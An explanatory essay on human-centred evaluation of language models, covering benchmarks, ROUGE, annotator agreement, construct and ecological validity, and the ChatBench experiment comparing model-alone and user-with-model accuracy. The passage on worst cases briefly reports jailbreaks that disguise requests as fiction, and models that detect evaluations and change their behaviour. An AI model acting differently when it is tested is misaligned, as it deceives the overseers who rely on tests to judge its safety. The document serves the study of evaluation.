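# Human-centred evaluation of language technologies: why it matters for real-world performance and impacts on people

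## How language technologies are scored, and what human-centred evaluation adds

Language technologies are computer systems that process or produce human language. They include machine translation, speech recognition, summarisation tools and chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of writing to generate text. Evaluation measures how good such a system is. Developers use the results to choose between versions of a model, companies use them to pick products, and regulators use them to judge safety. Most results are model-alone scores, which come from tests where a program gives the model a set of questions and counts the right answers. Joint performance is what a person achieves while using the same model, and a high score on either measure does not guarantee a high score on the other.

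In *Human-Centered Evaluation of Language Technologies*, Su Lin Blodgett, Jackie Cheung, Q. Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao (2024) argue that evaluation should centre on "people's needs, values, and interaction behaviors", so that its results reflect how a system performs in use and how it may affect people. The paper outlines a tutorial they gave in November 2024 at EMNLP, a leading conference on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that builds these systems. They borrow their methods from the social sciences and from human-computer interaction (HCI), a field that designs technologies and studies how people use them.

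### Benchmarks, metrics and ratings

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. In teaching slides with the same title as the tutorial, Xiao, Blodgett and colleagues divide a benchmark into the items, a way to judge the model's behaviour on each item, and a way to add up the judgements. GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, consists of grade-school word problems. A problem of this kind might be "Mara buys four packs of six pens and gives away five. How many does she have left?" The scoring rule is exact match, so an answer of 19 earns the point and "about twenty" earns nothing.

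Exact match works poorly when many different answers would be good, as in summarising a news story. For such tasks, researchers often use an automatic metric, a formula that compares the model's text with a reference text by a human writer. ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, counts overlapping words and phrases. Suppose the reference is "the company cut 200 jobs" and a model writes "the firm laid off 200 workers". Only "the" and "200" match. Precision (P), the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, is 2/6, and recall (R), the share of the reference's words that the model reproduced, is 2/5. The usual way to combine them is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which gives 0.36. A second model that writes "the company cut 200 prices" scores 0.80, even though its summary is false. Five-word summaries exaggerate the problem, but Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions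 for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, list the penalty on valid paraphrases among the shortcomings of ROUGE and of BLEU, its counterpart in translation.

The third method is to ask people to grade a single output or say which of two outputs they prefer. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), paid annotators graded chatbot answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, to produce data for training other models. In one example from the annotation guidelines, a user provides a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets a 4, while "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets a 3, presumably because the user had asked for one word.

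Human ratings are expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models to grade outputs. Ziems and colleagues find that these models agree with human experts on some tasks, but also favour their own outputs and apply criteria inconsistently.

### Needs, values and behaviour

The tutorial paper does not define its three terms individually, but the HCI studies used in the tutorial give them fairly definite meanings.

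A need is something a person has to get done in a particular setting, together with their limits of time, skill and equipment. One study in the tutorial's reading list concerns a writing tool for people with dyslexia who post on social media. These users need to be able to check a post themselves and feel safe publishing it. The tool's average grammar score on other people's sentences does not measure whether it meets that need.

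A value is something people want protected even when the task gets done, such as privacy, fair treatment or control over their own opinions. Xiao and colleagues describe an experiment on a writing assistant with a built-in slant. The researchers recorded each writer's attitude to the topic before and after the task, and crowd workers marked which side each sentence took. An essay could score well on any measure of prose quality even if the software had nudged its author towards its slant.

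Interaction behaviour is what people do with a system, such as how they phrase a request, what they leave out, whether they accept a suggestion, and what they try when they get stuck. Researchers studying a banking chatbot examined three months of logs from 1,685 users to see where conversations stalled and how customers coped. Benchmarks don't capture this behaviour because someone has already phrased every item properly.

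Human-centred evaluation is different from having people rate outputs. More than 95% of the prompts in HelpSteer2 came from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users post their conversations. About 1,000 annotators in the United States then graded new answers to these prompts on a five-point scale. Because the annotators hadn't written the prompts, they had to guess how well a reply matched "what the user was looking for", in the words of the guidelines. Ziems and colleagues point to evidence that annotators' evaluations differ from those of actual users. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a browser extension through which users, who know what the answers were for, report on their own conversations: what they wanted, how it went, and how satisfied they were on a scale from 1 to 5.

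Even then, the number measures how satisfied people are, which can differ from how much they benefit. Conversely, some HCI methods involve no users. In a cognitive walkthrough, experts step through a system as a user would and note where that user would get lost. To judge whether an evaluation is human-centred, it is therefore better to ask whether it considers the needs, values and behaviour of the people who will live with the system than whether a human takes part. An evaluation that considers these can detect what Liao and Xiao call the socio-technical gap, the difference between what people need in a setting and what the technology provides there.

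### Measuring something nobody can see

Helpfulness, like intelligence and social class, is hard to measure. Social scientists address this problem with measurement modelling, which *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought into computer science. Measurement modelling separates two things that people tend to conflate: the construct, which is the quality of interest and cannot be observed directly, and the operationalisation, which is the procedure that produces numbers to stand in for it.

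Their simplest example is height. If a person's true height is h, the nth measurement with a ruler is

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where εₙ is the error. As long as the errors average out to zero, the mean of many measurements settles on h. Take the heights from dating profiles instead and this fails. Men and women both overstate their height there, men by more, and no amount of averaging removes an error that leans one way. The same goes for ratings: a hundred annotators will cancel out each other's slips, but not a mistake they all share.

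A poorly chosen proxy measure can harm people. Some American healthcare systems picked patients for extra care using software that treated the highest expected cost as the greatest need. Black patients had different costs from white patients with the same needs because their access to care differed. Only 18% of the patients that one such model selected were Black.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, separate measurement into four successive levels, which can be illustrated with helpfulness in HelpSteer2. The background concept is everything people might mean by "helpful". The systematised concept is one explicit definition, here roughly that the response fits the spirit of what the prompt asked for. The instrument is the scale, the guidelines and the annotators. The measurements are the resulting scores, which averaged 2.87 out of 4. Wallach and colleagues want the systematised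 concept written down because people without technical training can debate a definition far more easily than an annotation pipeline.

The numbers then face two checks. Reliability is whether a measurement comes out the same when someone repeats it. Jacobs and Wallach give the case of a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. With ratings, the pressing matter is whether two annotators agree. Wang and colleagues report Cohen's kappa in its quadratic weighted form:

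κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is how often one annotator gave i and another gave j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often that would happen if they scored independently. Full agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and a disagreement of four points weighs sixteen times as much as a disagreement of one. For helpfulness, kappa began at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines, dropped unreliable annotators and kept only the three most similar ratings of each answer. It reached 0.791 once they removed answers on which the remaining ratings still differed by more than two points. In total, the team discarded about half of all annotations. Some of those were careless. Wang and colleagues accept that others may have come from people who found different things helpful, in which case discarding them raised reliability but lost information about users.

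The second check is construct validity, or whether the procedure measures what its makers say it measures. Construct validity is a matter of degree, and Jacobs and Wallach assess seven aspects of it.

| Aspect | What to check | The 0-to-4 helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the numbers look plausible? | Mostly. But a reply blaming eczema on a tainted soul gets 1 in the guidelines, not 0 |
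| Content | Does the procedure cover the whole construct? | Annotators see the answer, never what the user did with it |
| Convergent | Do the numbers agree with other sound measures of the construct? | One could compare them with ratings by the people who asked |
| Discriminant | Do they stay distinct from measures of other constructs? | Their correlation with correctness is 0.943 |
| Predictive | Do they predict related outcomes outside the procedure? | One could see whether users of higher-scoring models finish more tasks |
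| Hypothesis | Do they bear out what researchers have reason to expect? | Weakly: scores dip a little in longer conversations, where models tend to do worse |
| Consequential | What follows when people act on the numbers? | Developers train models towards the score, blind spots included |

The most striking result is the discriminant correlation of 0.943 between the helpfulness and correctness scores. They share about 89% of their variance, so for most purposes they measure the same thing. Wang and colleagues explain that nearly all the answers were coherent, so helpfulness depended on factual accuracy. That may be true, but one would also expect this result if annotators could not tell whether an answer was useful and judged whether it was true instead. A later dataset in the same series, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), fits either explanation. In it, 49.4% of annotators' written reasons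 for preferring an answer contain words related to correctness, 31.2% contain words related to length, and 16.5% contain words such as "helpful" or "useful".

Users played no part in the checking stage either. Wang and colleagues used MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, to test whether their data made chatbots more helpful, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used as judges in this way.

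### Whether a result carries over

A sound measurement can still lack ecological validity, the degree to which a test result holds in the real setting of interest. In 2001, the psychologist Mark Schmuckler proposed that researchers assess it along three dimensions, which *Ecological Validity* (Schmuckler, 2026) illustrates with childhood aggression: the setting (free play in a schoolyard), the stimuli (the exchanges between children that lead up to a fight) and the response (the blow itself and the harm it does).

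Xiao and colleagues apply the three dimensions of context, stimuli and response to language technologies. For a chatbot that helps tenants dispute deductions from a deposit, the context is a tenant with a deadline and a lease they only half understand, whereas an annotator gets a tidy paragraph and no deadline. The stimuli are the live product's answers, delays and errors, rather than a batch of answers that a researcher picked beforehand. The response is whether the tenant sends a dispute letter and what they put in it, rather than a score from 0 to 4. A study can do well on one dimension and badly on another. For example, it might have real tenants use the real product but only ask them whether they liked it.

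Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, call the popular concept of ecological validity ill-formed. The term was introduced in the 1940s for a specific correlation between what reaches the senses and the object out in the world, but psychologists now use it loosely to criticise laboratory experiments they dislike. Schmuckler makes a similar complaint. Holleman and colleagues advise researchers to name the particular context they want to learn about rather than appealing to "the real world" in general. This seems right for chatbots too, since a tenant and a housing lawyer may get quite different things out of the same one. An hour in a laboratory may be enough to study how people first use an unfamiliar tool, though it would be a poor guide to how they use one every day for a year.

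### Trials and intervals

To learn whether the tenants' chatbot makes any difference, a researcher needs to compare tenants with and without it. If tenants choose for themselves, those who use it may be better organised (or more desperate) than those who don't. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the chatbot at random. The two groups then differ at the start only by chance, so a large enough difference between them afterwards suggests that the chatbot caused it.

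A small trial may not show whether a chatbot helps. Suppose each group has 100 tenants, and 70 with the chatbot recover their money compared with 60 without it. The difference is 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is this estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error here is √(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 0.067, so the interval runs from −3 to 23 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true effect. This interval includes zero, so researchers could not tell from this trial whether the chatbot helps at all. With 1,000 tenants in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from 6 to 14 points, which would be fairly clear evidence that the chatbot helps.

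### How benchmarks fare on these checks

Most benchmarks come with no such interval. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review started from 46,114 papers published at six leading machine-learning and NLP conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened them down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those, excluded another 77 and coded the rest against a common list of questions.

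Just over half of the benchmarks (53.4%) came with any evidence of construct validity. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned concepts that researchers disagree about, such as harmlessness. Exact match was the most common scoring rule, used at least in part by 81.3%, compared with 13.0% for human ratings. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and even these can leave out part of what a person would do. In the review's example, which is writing a database query from a request in plain English, someone has already worked out what to ask for.

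The decimals make these percentages look more precise than they are. Two people independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate, averaging 0.524 on a kappa-type scale. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies publish on their own. Still, the overall finding would change only if a recount gave very different percentages.

Bean and colleagues judge the GSM8K benchmark a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they have two reservations. Models do markedly worse on new problems of the same type, probably because the original problems were in their training data, and people treat a result about school mathematics as evidence of "logical reasoning".

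A year later, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight that gave unusable rankings, and compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as much as benchmarks within each category agreed with one another, although benchmarks in the same category should agree more. A shared scoring format, such as having a language model grade free-text answers, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

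Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks (difference in average correlation 0.15, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). A typical BBQ item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might pick John, but so might one that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues say that this score is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model, so a customer who reads it as a fairness result may largely be seeing another measure of reasoning.

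Part of the overlap between labels may be real, because a stronger model tends to do better on everything, and Desai and colleagues did not subtract that common factor. Benchmarks that measure whether a model refuses harmless requests did pass, as they were clearly distinct from tests of capability. But the study compared benchmarks only with each other. Even if every ranking had agreed perfectly, that would not show whether people get more done with the top-ranked model.

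## The argument for starting from people's needs

In their position paper *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, Liao and Xiao (2023) propose that evaluators find out what people need in the settings where a model will be used, and then judge the model by how well it meets those needs. The paper contains no experiment. Liao and Xiao complain that researchers rarely ask who should care about an evaluation's results, or what those people should do with them. They are thinking mainly of the product managers, designers and developers who must decide whether to build on a particular model.

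### Why Ackerman expected the gap to last

The idea of a gap between what people need and what technology provides comes from *The Intellectual Challenge of CSCW* (Ackerman, 2000), a paper about office software and the early web. CSCW stands for computer-supported cooperative work, the study of software that people use together.

Ackerman's main example was the Platform for Privacy Preferences, a proposed web standard. A website would send the browser a machine-readable statement of its privacy practices, and the browser would compare this with preferences that the user had set. Setting these preferences was difficult. Ackerman might want to hide his telephone number from students but not from colleagues, so he could sort people into those groups. But he would then need an exception for a prized honours student who had to ring him at home. People handle such exceptions all day without thinking,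 but to use the software, Ackerman would have to foresee each one and enter it. The standard already described privacy practices along eight dimensions, and its designers had dropped others, such as how long a site might keep the data, because they were nearly intractable.

Ackerman traced the gap to three shortcomings of software. It misses fine distinctions that people draw from context and shared history. It makes people announce a change of role, such as from teacher to friend, that they would normally make without comment. And it requires a definite answer where people prefer to leave things vague.

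He called the gap inherent, but his main evidence that it would last was that researchers had tried to close it for at least 20 years and failed. He admitted that he could not rule out a technical solution and mentioned neural networks as a candidate. He also thought people would adapt to the software, but he did not want this to happen unnoticed. He borrowed an example from the critic Neil Postman, numerical grades, which a Cambridge academic introduced in 1792. People now take grading so much for granted that they overuse intelligence tests.

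Language models have weakened part of this case. Ackerman could now state his rule about students, including the exception, in a sentence, and a chatbot would probably follow it. But it couldn't take into account anything he left out, such as the fact that this student once rang at midnight. Liao and Xiao still treat the gap as inevitable, on the grounds that any program has to simplify the activity it supports. Their proposal requires only the weaker claim that the gap is wider in some settings than in others, and that people have to study a setting to find out how wide it is there.

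### One model, many applications

Developers used to build one system for translation and another for summaries. Now a single model does both, and is also used in search tools and writing assistants. Liao and Xiao call this homogenisation. It means that a weakness in one model can reach every product built on it, and the company that trained the model cannot foresee all those products. Pooling many old tests into one large benchmark only partly solves this problem. BIG-bench combines more than 200 tasks, but a product manager learns little from it if none of them resembles the product.

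Liao and Xiao set two goals. The first is to study people's needs, values and activities where they use models, and to turn the findings into something evaluators can work with, such as a list of typical uses and what people require in each. The second is to develop evaluation methods that are valid proxies for those requirements. They call such a proxy a "first-order approximation", Ackerman's term for a workable solution that covers part of the problem and has known shortcomings. Email, one of Ackerman's examples, often strips a message of its context but has still been extremely successful.

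Liao and Xiao illustrate the second goal with an app that summarises earlier emails and chats to help the user write the next message. They suppose research has found that the summary should cover the important points, be easy to understand, and help the user decide what to write. A standard benchmark would compare the summary with a reference, perhaps the preview sentences that journalists wrote for a news story. This comparison barely measures whether the summary helps the user decide what to write. Asking a rater whether the summary is fluent has the same problem, because the rater has no message to answer. A field study of people answering their own messages could measure this. Researchers could then use the results to design a rating form, and use the ratings to check an automatic metric. Because the requirements are hypothetical, the example illustrates the method but is not evidence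 that it works.

### The argument in four premises

Liao and Xiao do not lay their case out formally, but it comes to this:

1. Evaluations exist to inform decisions about use.
2. Use involves people whose requirements vary by setting.
3. A score supports a decision only if it tracks those requirements.
4. For many scores, nobody has shown that they do.

The argument implies that many people who choose a model by its scores are guessing, and that the two goals are a sensible remedy, but some of its premises need revision.

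### What evaluations are for

Not all evaluations exist to inform decisions about use. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) point out that the answer to "Is this a good glass?" depends on whether the glass is for a toddler or for serving wine to the boss. They distinguish learner-centric evaluation, which compares methods of training a model, from application-centric evaluation, which predicts what will happen when a model is used alongside people and other software. A fixed test without users is a reasonable way for a researcher to find out whether a new training method beats the old one.

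Hutchinson and colleagues read 200 papers published between 2017 and 2021 at leading conferences on NLP and computer vision. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data, although data in real use rarely matches that distribution. None of the papers analysed fairness. Only 31 reported statistical significance and 26 gave error bars, which is a weakness even when the aim is only to compare methods.

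But researchers are rarely the only people who use benchmark scores, since companies and regulators rely on them too. So the premise holds for any score that someone uses to decide whether or how to use a technology, whatever the benchmark's inventor intended. Liao and Xiao's argument requires only this narrower version of the premise.

### What accuracy leaves out

Someone who picks a model for its accuracy is making several assumptions at once, and Hutchinson and colleagues separate six of them. Let U stand for usefulness, X for what goes into the model, Ŷ for its answers and Y for the right answers. Lower-case letters stand for single cases, E for an average, P for a probability and a dash (′) for test data. The reasoning then goes:

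Understand(model + setting) ≈ U(model + setting) ≈ U(Ŷ, X, Y) ≈ U(Ŷ, Y) ≈ E[U(ŷ, y)] ≈ P(ŷ = y) ≈ P(ŷ′ = y′)

It begins with everything one would want to know about a model in its setting and ends with the share of correct answers on a test. Each ≈ stands for one assumption. The table lists the assumptions in order and applies them to the chatbot for tenants disputing deposit deductions.

| Assumption | What it leaves out | In the tenants' case |
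|---|---|---|
| Only consequences count | How the model came about, and duties owed to people | Whether the annotators got fair pay |
| Inputs, answers and right answers sum up the setting | People and systems that react to the model | Landlords who start writing their replies with a chatbot |
| Once the model has answered, the input no longer matters | Differences between groups and kinds of case | More mistakes for tenants writing in a second language |
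| Every effect fits on one scale | Harms and benefits that people can't easily compare | An afternoon saved for one tenant, a lost home for another |
| All errors are equally bad | How serious a mistake is | A wrong deadline counts the same as a wrong postcode |
| The test data resemble real use | Change over time, and rare cases | Questions written before the law changed |

Hardly anyone would defend all six assumptions, but Hutchinson and colleagues argue that even sophisticated evaluations avoid only one or two. For example, a fairness test that compares error rates between groups takes differences in the input into account, but it usually still relies on the assumption that the test data resemble real use.

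The point about annotators' pay goes further than Liao and Xiao's proposal, since even the most realistic study of users would not reveal it. Ziems and colleagues add the workers who read disturbing material to make models safer, and the people whose writing went into the training data without their knowledge. They also discuss people who are affected by a system but never use it. When a doctor uses a language model to take clinical notes, the patient has a stake in those notes, and the family, the insurer and the hospital's managers may have one too.

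These people can want different things. The doctor may want the notes finished quickly, while the patient mostly cares that they include the allergy. An evaluation that asked only doctors would use a human-centred method but could still miss the mistake that matters most. Ziems and colleagues suggest asking who had no say in the design and who is most likely to be harmed, though they offer no formula for whose interests come first. Hutchinson and colleagues recommend adding comments from affected people to the metrics, even if there are only a handful. This is sensible, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give the comments, which is as much a moral and political decision as a technical one.

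### How much requirements vary

There is good experimental evidence that a model's value depends on the task. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and randomly assigned each person one of 13 language models or none. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Experienced professionals graded the results on a seven-point scale. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more.

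With a model, average earnings rose from $0.73 to $1.79 a minute. The gain was $1.58 a minute for analysis and writing. For tasks with several steps in other software, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gain was $0.34, which Merali could not distinguish from zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). Participants had only a text chat window, so a model that could operate the spreadsheet itself might have helped far more. That also supports the premise, because it means a model's value depends on the tools around it.

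Variation between settings is a difficulty for Liao and Xiao too. If every setting had its own requirements, a buyer could learn nothing from a result obtained in a different setting, and nobody can test every setting. Liao and Xiao leave open how broad a "use case" should be and whether requirements differ enough between uses to justify separate tests. "Summarising messages" might be the right level, or it might be too broad because it covers both a family chat and a legal dispute.

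### The comparison with IQ tests

Evaluators might avoid this problem by measuring general ability. Schools and employers use standardised tests without simulating every course or job. Evaluators could similarly test a model's reasoning and leave its specific uses to others.

In response to this objection, Liao and Xiao say that education researchers spent decades checking standardised tests against people's later studies and careers. Critics still say the tests fail people who took unusual paths through life. Anyone who appeals to IQ tests should therefore want the same kind of evidence for models, namely records of where they succeeded and failed in use. Liao and Xiao add that models affect people in ways that human intelligence does not, so a pattern found in people may not carry over.

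The reply is good, but it leaves room for general ability tests that predict how people fare with a model. They call it "problematic, even irresponsible" for the field to orient itself around abilities without considering use, and that criticism would not apply to such tests.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes scales that measure how much of each ability a task demands and how much a model has. The researchers used these measurements to predict whether each of 15 language models would succeed on particular items from 63 tasks. Their predictions were better than those of other methods, especially on tasks and benchmarks that were new to the predictor. This is strong evidence that general abilities can explain a model's results. But predicting whether a person using the model gets the right result would be a further step.

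### Whether benchmarks predict usefulness well enough

A more practical objection is that the people who choose models don't need a perfect measure. If better scores usually go with happier users, a cheap benchmark may be good enough.

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four Llama 2 chat models from Meta. The researchers compared the models' results on 160 benchmarks with the judgements of 2,104 paid annotators. The annotators saw a reply or conversation from a Llama model next to one from GPT-3.5 and marked on a seven-point scale which they preferred. At least three annotators judged each of the 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with these preferences.

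Ratings on safety and on prompts designed to provoke dishonest or harmful answers tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. Ratings for help with language showed no clear relation to most benchmarks. That category includes requests people really make of chatbots, such as making a note to a neighbour about parking sound friendlier.

The bigger problem is that the study included only four models. With four data points, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The models also came from one family and differed mainly in size, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Any two measures that grow with size will correlate with each other. Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted each model's ratings from the other three models, but they warn against reading too much into this.

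Even a high correlation between benchmark scores and users' success across many models may not help a buyer choose among the top few. Suppose five models score 40, 60, 80, 81 and 82 on a benchmark, and their users complete 30, 50, 70, 66 and 62% of their tasks, respectively. The correlation is 0.97. A buyer could use the benchmark to rule out the two weakest models, but picking the highest scorer of the remaining three would give them the one whose users complete the fewest tasks.

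Evidence from live interaction is less favourable to benchmarks. Ziems and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of 20 datasets for audio models, in which Li and colleagues found that no single benchmark strongly correlated with how the models did in interactive use.

Merali's trial shows most clearly what can go wrong, though it also offers some support for the other side. For the analysis and writing tasks, Merali had experts grade the models' unaided answers as well, which gives a model-alone score. These grades rose by 0.51 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used in training, and the best models averaged above 6 out of 7. People without a model averaged 3.52, while those with one averaged about 4.35, and which model they had made no detectable difference (p ≈ 0.85).

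Merali concludes that people improved weak drafts and made strong ones worse. Participants may also have told the model less about the task than the researchers did when testing it alone. Either way, a manager who bought a stronger model would have got reports sooner, but not better ones. Each year of progress in models cut the time per task by about 8%, or two minutes on a 25-minute task. A test of the models' unaided work would not have shown that the benefit to people was speed rather than quality.

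In this trial, the model alone earned a 6 and a person with the same model earned 4.35, so a firm might do better to leave the person out. The model-alone grade is the relevant one for that decision, as it is for agents that work without supervision. But the trial does not show that a firm could safely leave the person out, because the tasks were short and somebody else had already specified them.

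### When the worst case matters

Some decisions depend on the most dangerous things a model can do. For example, a company that wants to know whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack learns little from studying typical users, because they will never try to carry one out.

Averages are particularly misleading when people attack a system. Suppose a model refuses 99 out of 100 attempts to get harmful instructions. An attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). When nobody knows how people will use a system, Hutchinson and colleagues themselves recommend adversarial testing, in which testers look for the inputs that produce the most harmful outputs. Ziems and colleagues describe how attackers disguise requests as fiction or retrain a model on harmful examples. A test of ordinary use would include few of these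 attacks.

This objection refutes the premise that a score must reflect the needs of the model's users. A score should reflect whatever the decision depends on, which may be the safety of people who need protection from a user. Their safety is still a human need, but averaging over typical users is the wrong way to measure it.

Even so, realism matters in tests of danger. An attacker is also a person working with a model, and the harm depends on what the two can achieve together. *AAP's 2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for a report by an international group of experts, mentions that some models can distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour. A test that these models recognise may therefore underestimate the danger. Typical use matters again once a company adds safeguards, because overly strict ones also block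 legitimate questions about medicine or law.

### How much evidence is missing

The remaining premise, that many scores have not been shown to track people's requirements, is the best supported. Bean and colleagues found a general shortage of validity evidence, and only 31.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with a comparison to a more realistic setting, which is the evidence a buyer would most want.

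When questions are reused to test a model, a gap between the test and real use can go unnoticed. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, which an engineer or accountant can hardly do. A model's AIME score would therefore not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

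A benchmark that nobody has checked against real use may still predict real-world performance well. However, *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's website for AI policy, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the finding that evaluations often fail to anticipate real-world performance. "Often" does not specify how frequently this happens, and the rate probably varies a great deal between uses. To measure it, researchers have to take one use at a time and compare the score with what happened to people.

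### Where the debate stands in 2026

By 2026, much of what Liao and Xiao asked for had become part of a broader programme. Ziems and colleagues want users and other affected people to take part at every stage of a model's development, starting with the choice of training data. They divide evaluation into three levels: what the model produces, how people experience it, and what it does to society. They recommend moving away from exam-style tests towards what Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) call centaur evaluations, in which the evaluator grades what a person and a model produce together.

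They would keep benchmarks, which they find useful for comparing models, and they see promise in specialised ones, for instance in law and medicine. They do not expect a single human-centred test to replace benchmarks, since people disagree about what counts as a benefit or a harm. They suggest studying effects on people through randomised trials, such as one in which some tutors got suggestions from a language model during real lessons and others taught without it. They concede that such studies are more complex and expensive.

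How long a study should last is also unsettled. Ziems and colleagues warn that people tend to overrate a new tool because it is new, so a single session can make it look better than it is. But a short test can also underrate a tool. In a longer study they describe, people using a tool for writing social media threads about science found it even more useful once they were used to it, apparently because they had learned to adapt its prompts to their own purposes.

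## Exam questions answered by people using a chatbot: the ChatBench experiment

The most direct way to compare a model-alone score with joint performance is to measure both on the same questions. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) did this in *ChatBench* with 396 exam questions, two language models and 650 people.

The ChatBench questions came from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25% right. OpenAI, Google and Meta have published MMLU scores for their models. Leaderboards usually give the model the whole question with its options and require a single-letter answer, which a program can mark by exact match. Some MMLU questions contain mistakes, so Chang and colleagues started from sets that other researchers had checked by hand. They then gave these questions to o1,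 an OpenAI reasoning model, and rechecked every one it got wrong.

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) introduced the forerunner of this experiment, HALIE, a framework for studying people and models together. Benchmarks usually measure the quality of a finished output as judged by an outsider. HALIE also covers the process of producing it, the user's own view, and preferences such as enjoyment. Lee and colleagues applied it to five tasks, from crossword puzzles to inventing metaphors, with three versions of GPT-3 and with Jurassic-1. Across 1,015 recorded sessions, the model that did worst without users sometimes did as well as the others, or better, when people used it. But the study used only 30 MMLU questions, too few to compare academic subjects.

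### How the experiment worked

Chang and colleagues used five MMLU question sets: elementary, high-school and college mathematics (228 questions in all), conceptual physics (84), and moral scenarios (84). The moral scenarios ask whether someone in a short story did wrong. The researchers recruited participants in the United States through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. The task took about 25 minutes and paid $5, plus 10 cents for each correct answer.

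Each participant worked on one subject. They answered three questions without help, which gave the user-alone score, and then nine with a chatbot. They were randomly assigned either GPT-4o, a strong OpenAI model, or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller one from Meta. Both were labelled "AI Chatbot" on screen. Participants had to send at least one message per question and could not copy and paste the question text.

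The researchers also randomly assigned people to one of two conditions. In the answer-first condition, people tried each of the nine questions alone before using the chatbot, so the researchers could compare the same person's answers with and without it. Because working on a problem first may change how someone uses a chatbot, people in the direct-to-AI condition had it from the start.

The researchers measured each model alone in two main ways, asking every question 50 times. The letter-only method is the one leaderboards use. The free-text method gives the model the question and options without instructions, so it can respond in any form. GPT-4o then extracts the final answer from the response.

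### One question, measured three ways

One of the high-school questions concerns a bag with 4 red and 6 blue marbles. Someone takes out a marble, keeps it out, and takes another. What is the chance that the two have the same colour? The options are 1/8, 8/15, 1/15 and 7/15.

The first measurement is of a person working alone. They need to add the chance of two reds to the chance of two blues:

(4/10 × 3/9) + (6/10 × 5/9) = 42/90 = 7/15

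On high-school mathematics as a whole, people got 41% to 45% right without help.

The second involves the model alone. GPT-4o scored 49% on these questions under the letter-only rule, which makes it name an option without writing out the sum, and 85% when it could show its working.

The third measurement is of people using the model, GPT-4o, who got 70% right if they went straight to it and 73% if they first answered on their own. They might miss questions that the model would get right alone if they leave out a detail. For example, suppose someone types, "4 red marbles, 6 blue, I pick one twice, what are the odds they match?" without saying that the first marble stays out of the bag. If the model assumes it goes back in, it correctly calculates (4/10)² + (6/10)² = 0.52. This isn't among the options, so the person picks the nearest, 8/15 (about 0.53), which is wrong because it is the chance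 of drawing two different colours.

### What the model-alone scores predicted

The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each subject. The user-alone figures differ between the two halves because a different group of people used each model.

| Model and subject | User alone | Model, letter-only | Model, free-text | User with model, direct-to-AI | User with model, answer-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
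| GPT-4o: elementary maths | 78 | 74 | 99 | 92 | 90 |
| GPT-4o: high-school maths | 41 | 49 | 85 | 70 | 73 |
| GPT-4o: college maths | 28 | 44 | 73 | 52 | 52 |
| GPT-4o: physics | 55 | 96 | 97 | 84 | 84 |
| GPT-4o: moral scenarios | 73 | 80 | 72 | 79 | 78 |
| Llama: elementary maths | 81 | 43 | 88 | 86 | 90 |
| Llama: high-school maths | 45 | 30 | 64 | 62 | 64 |
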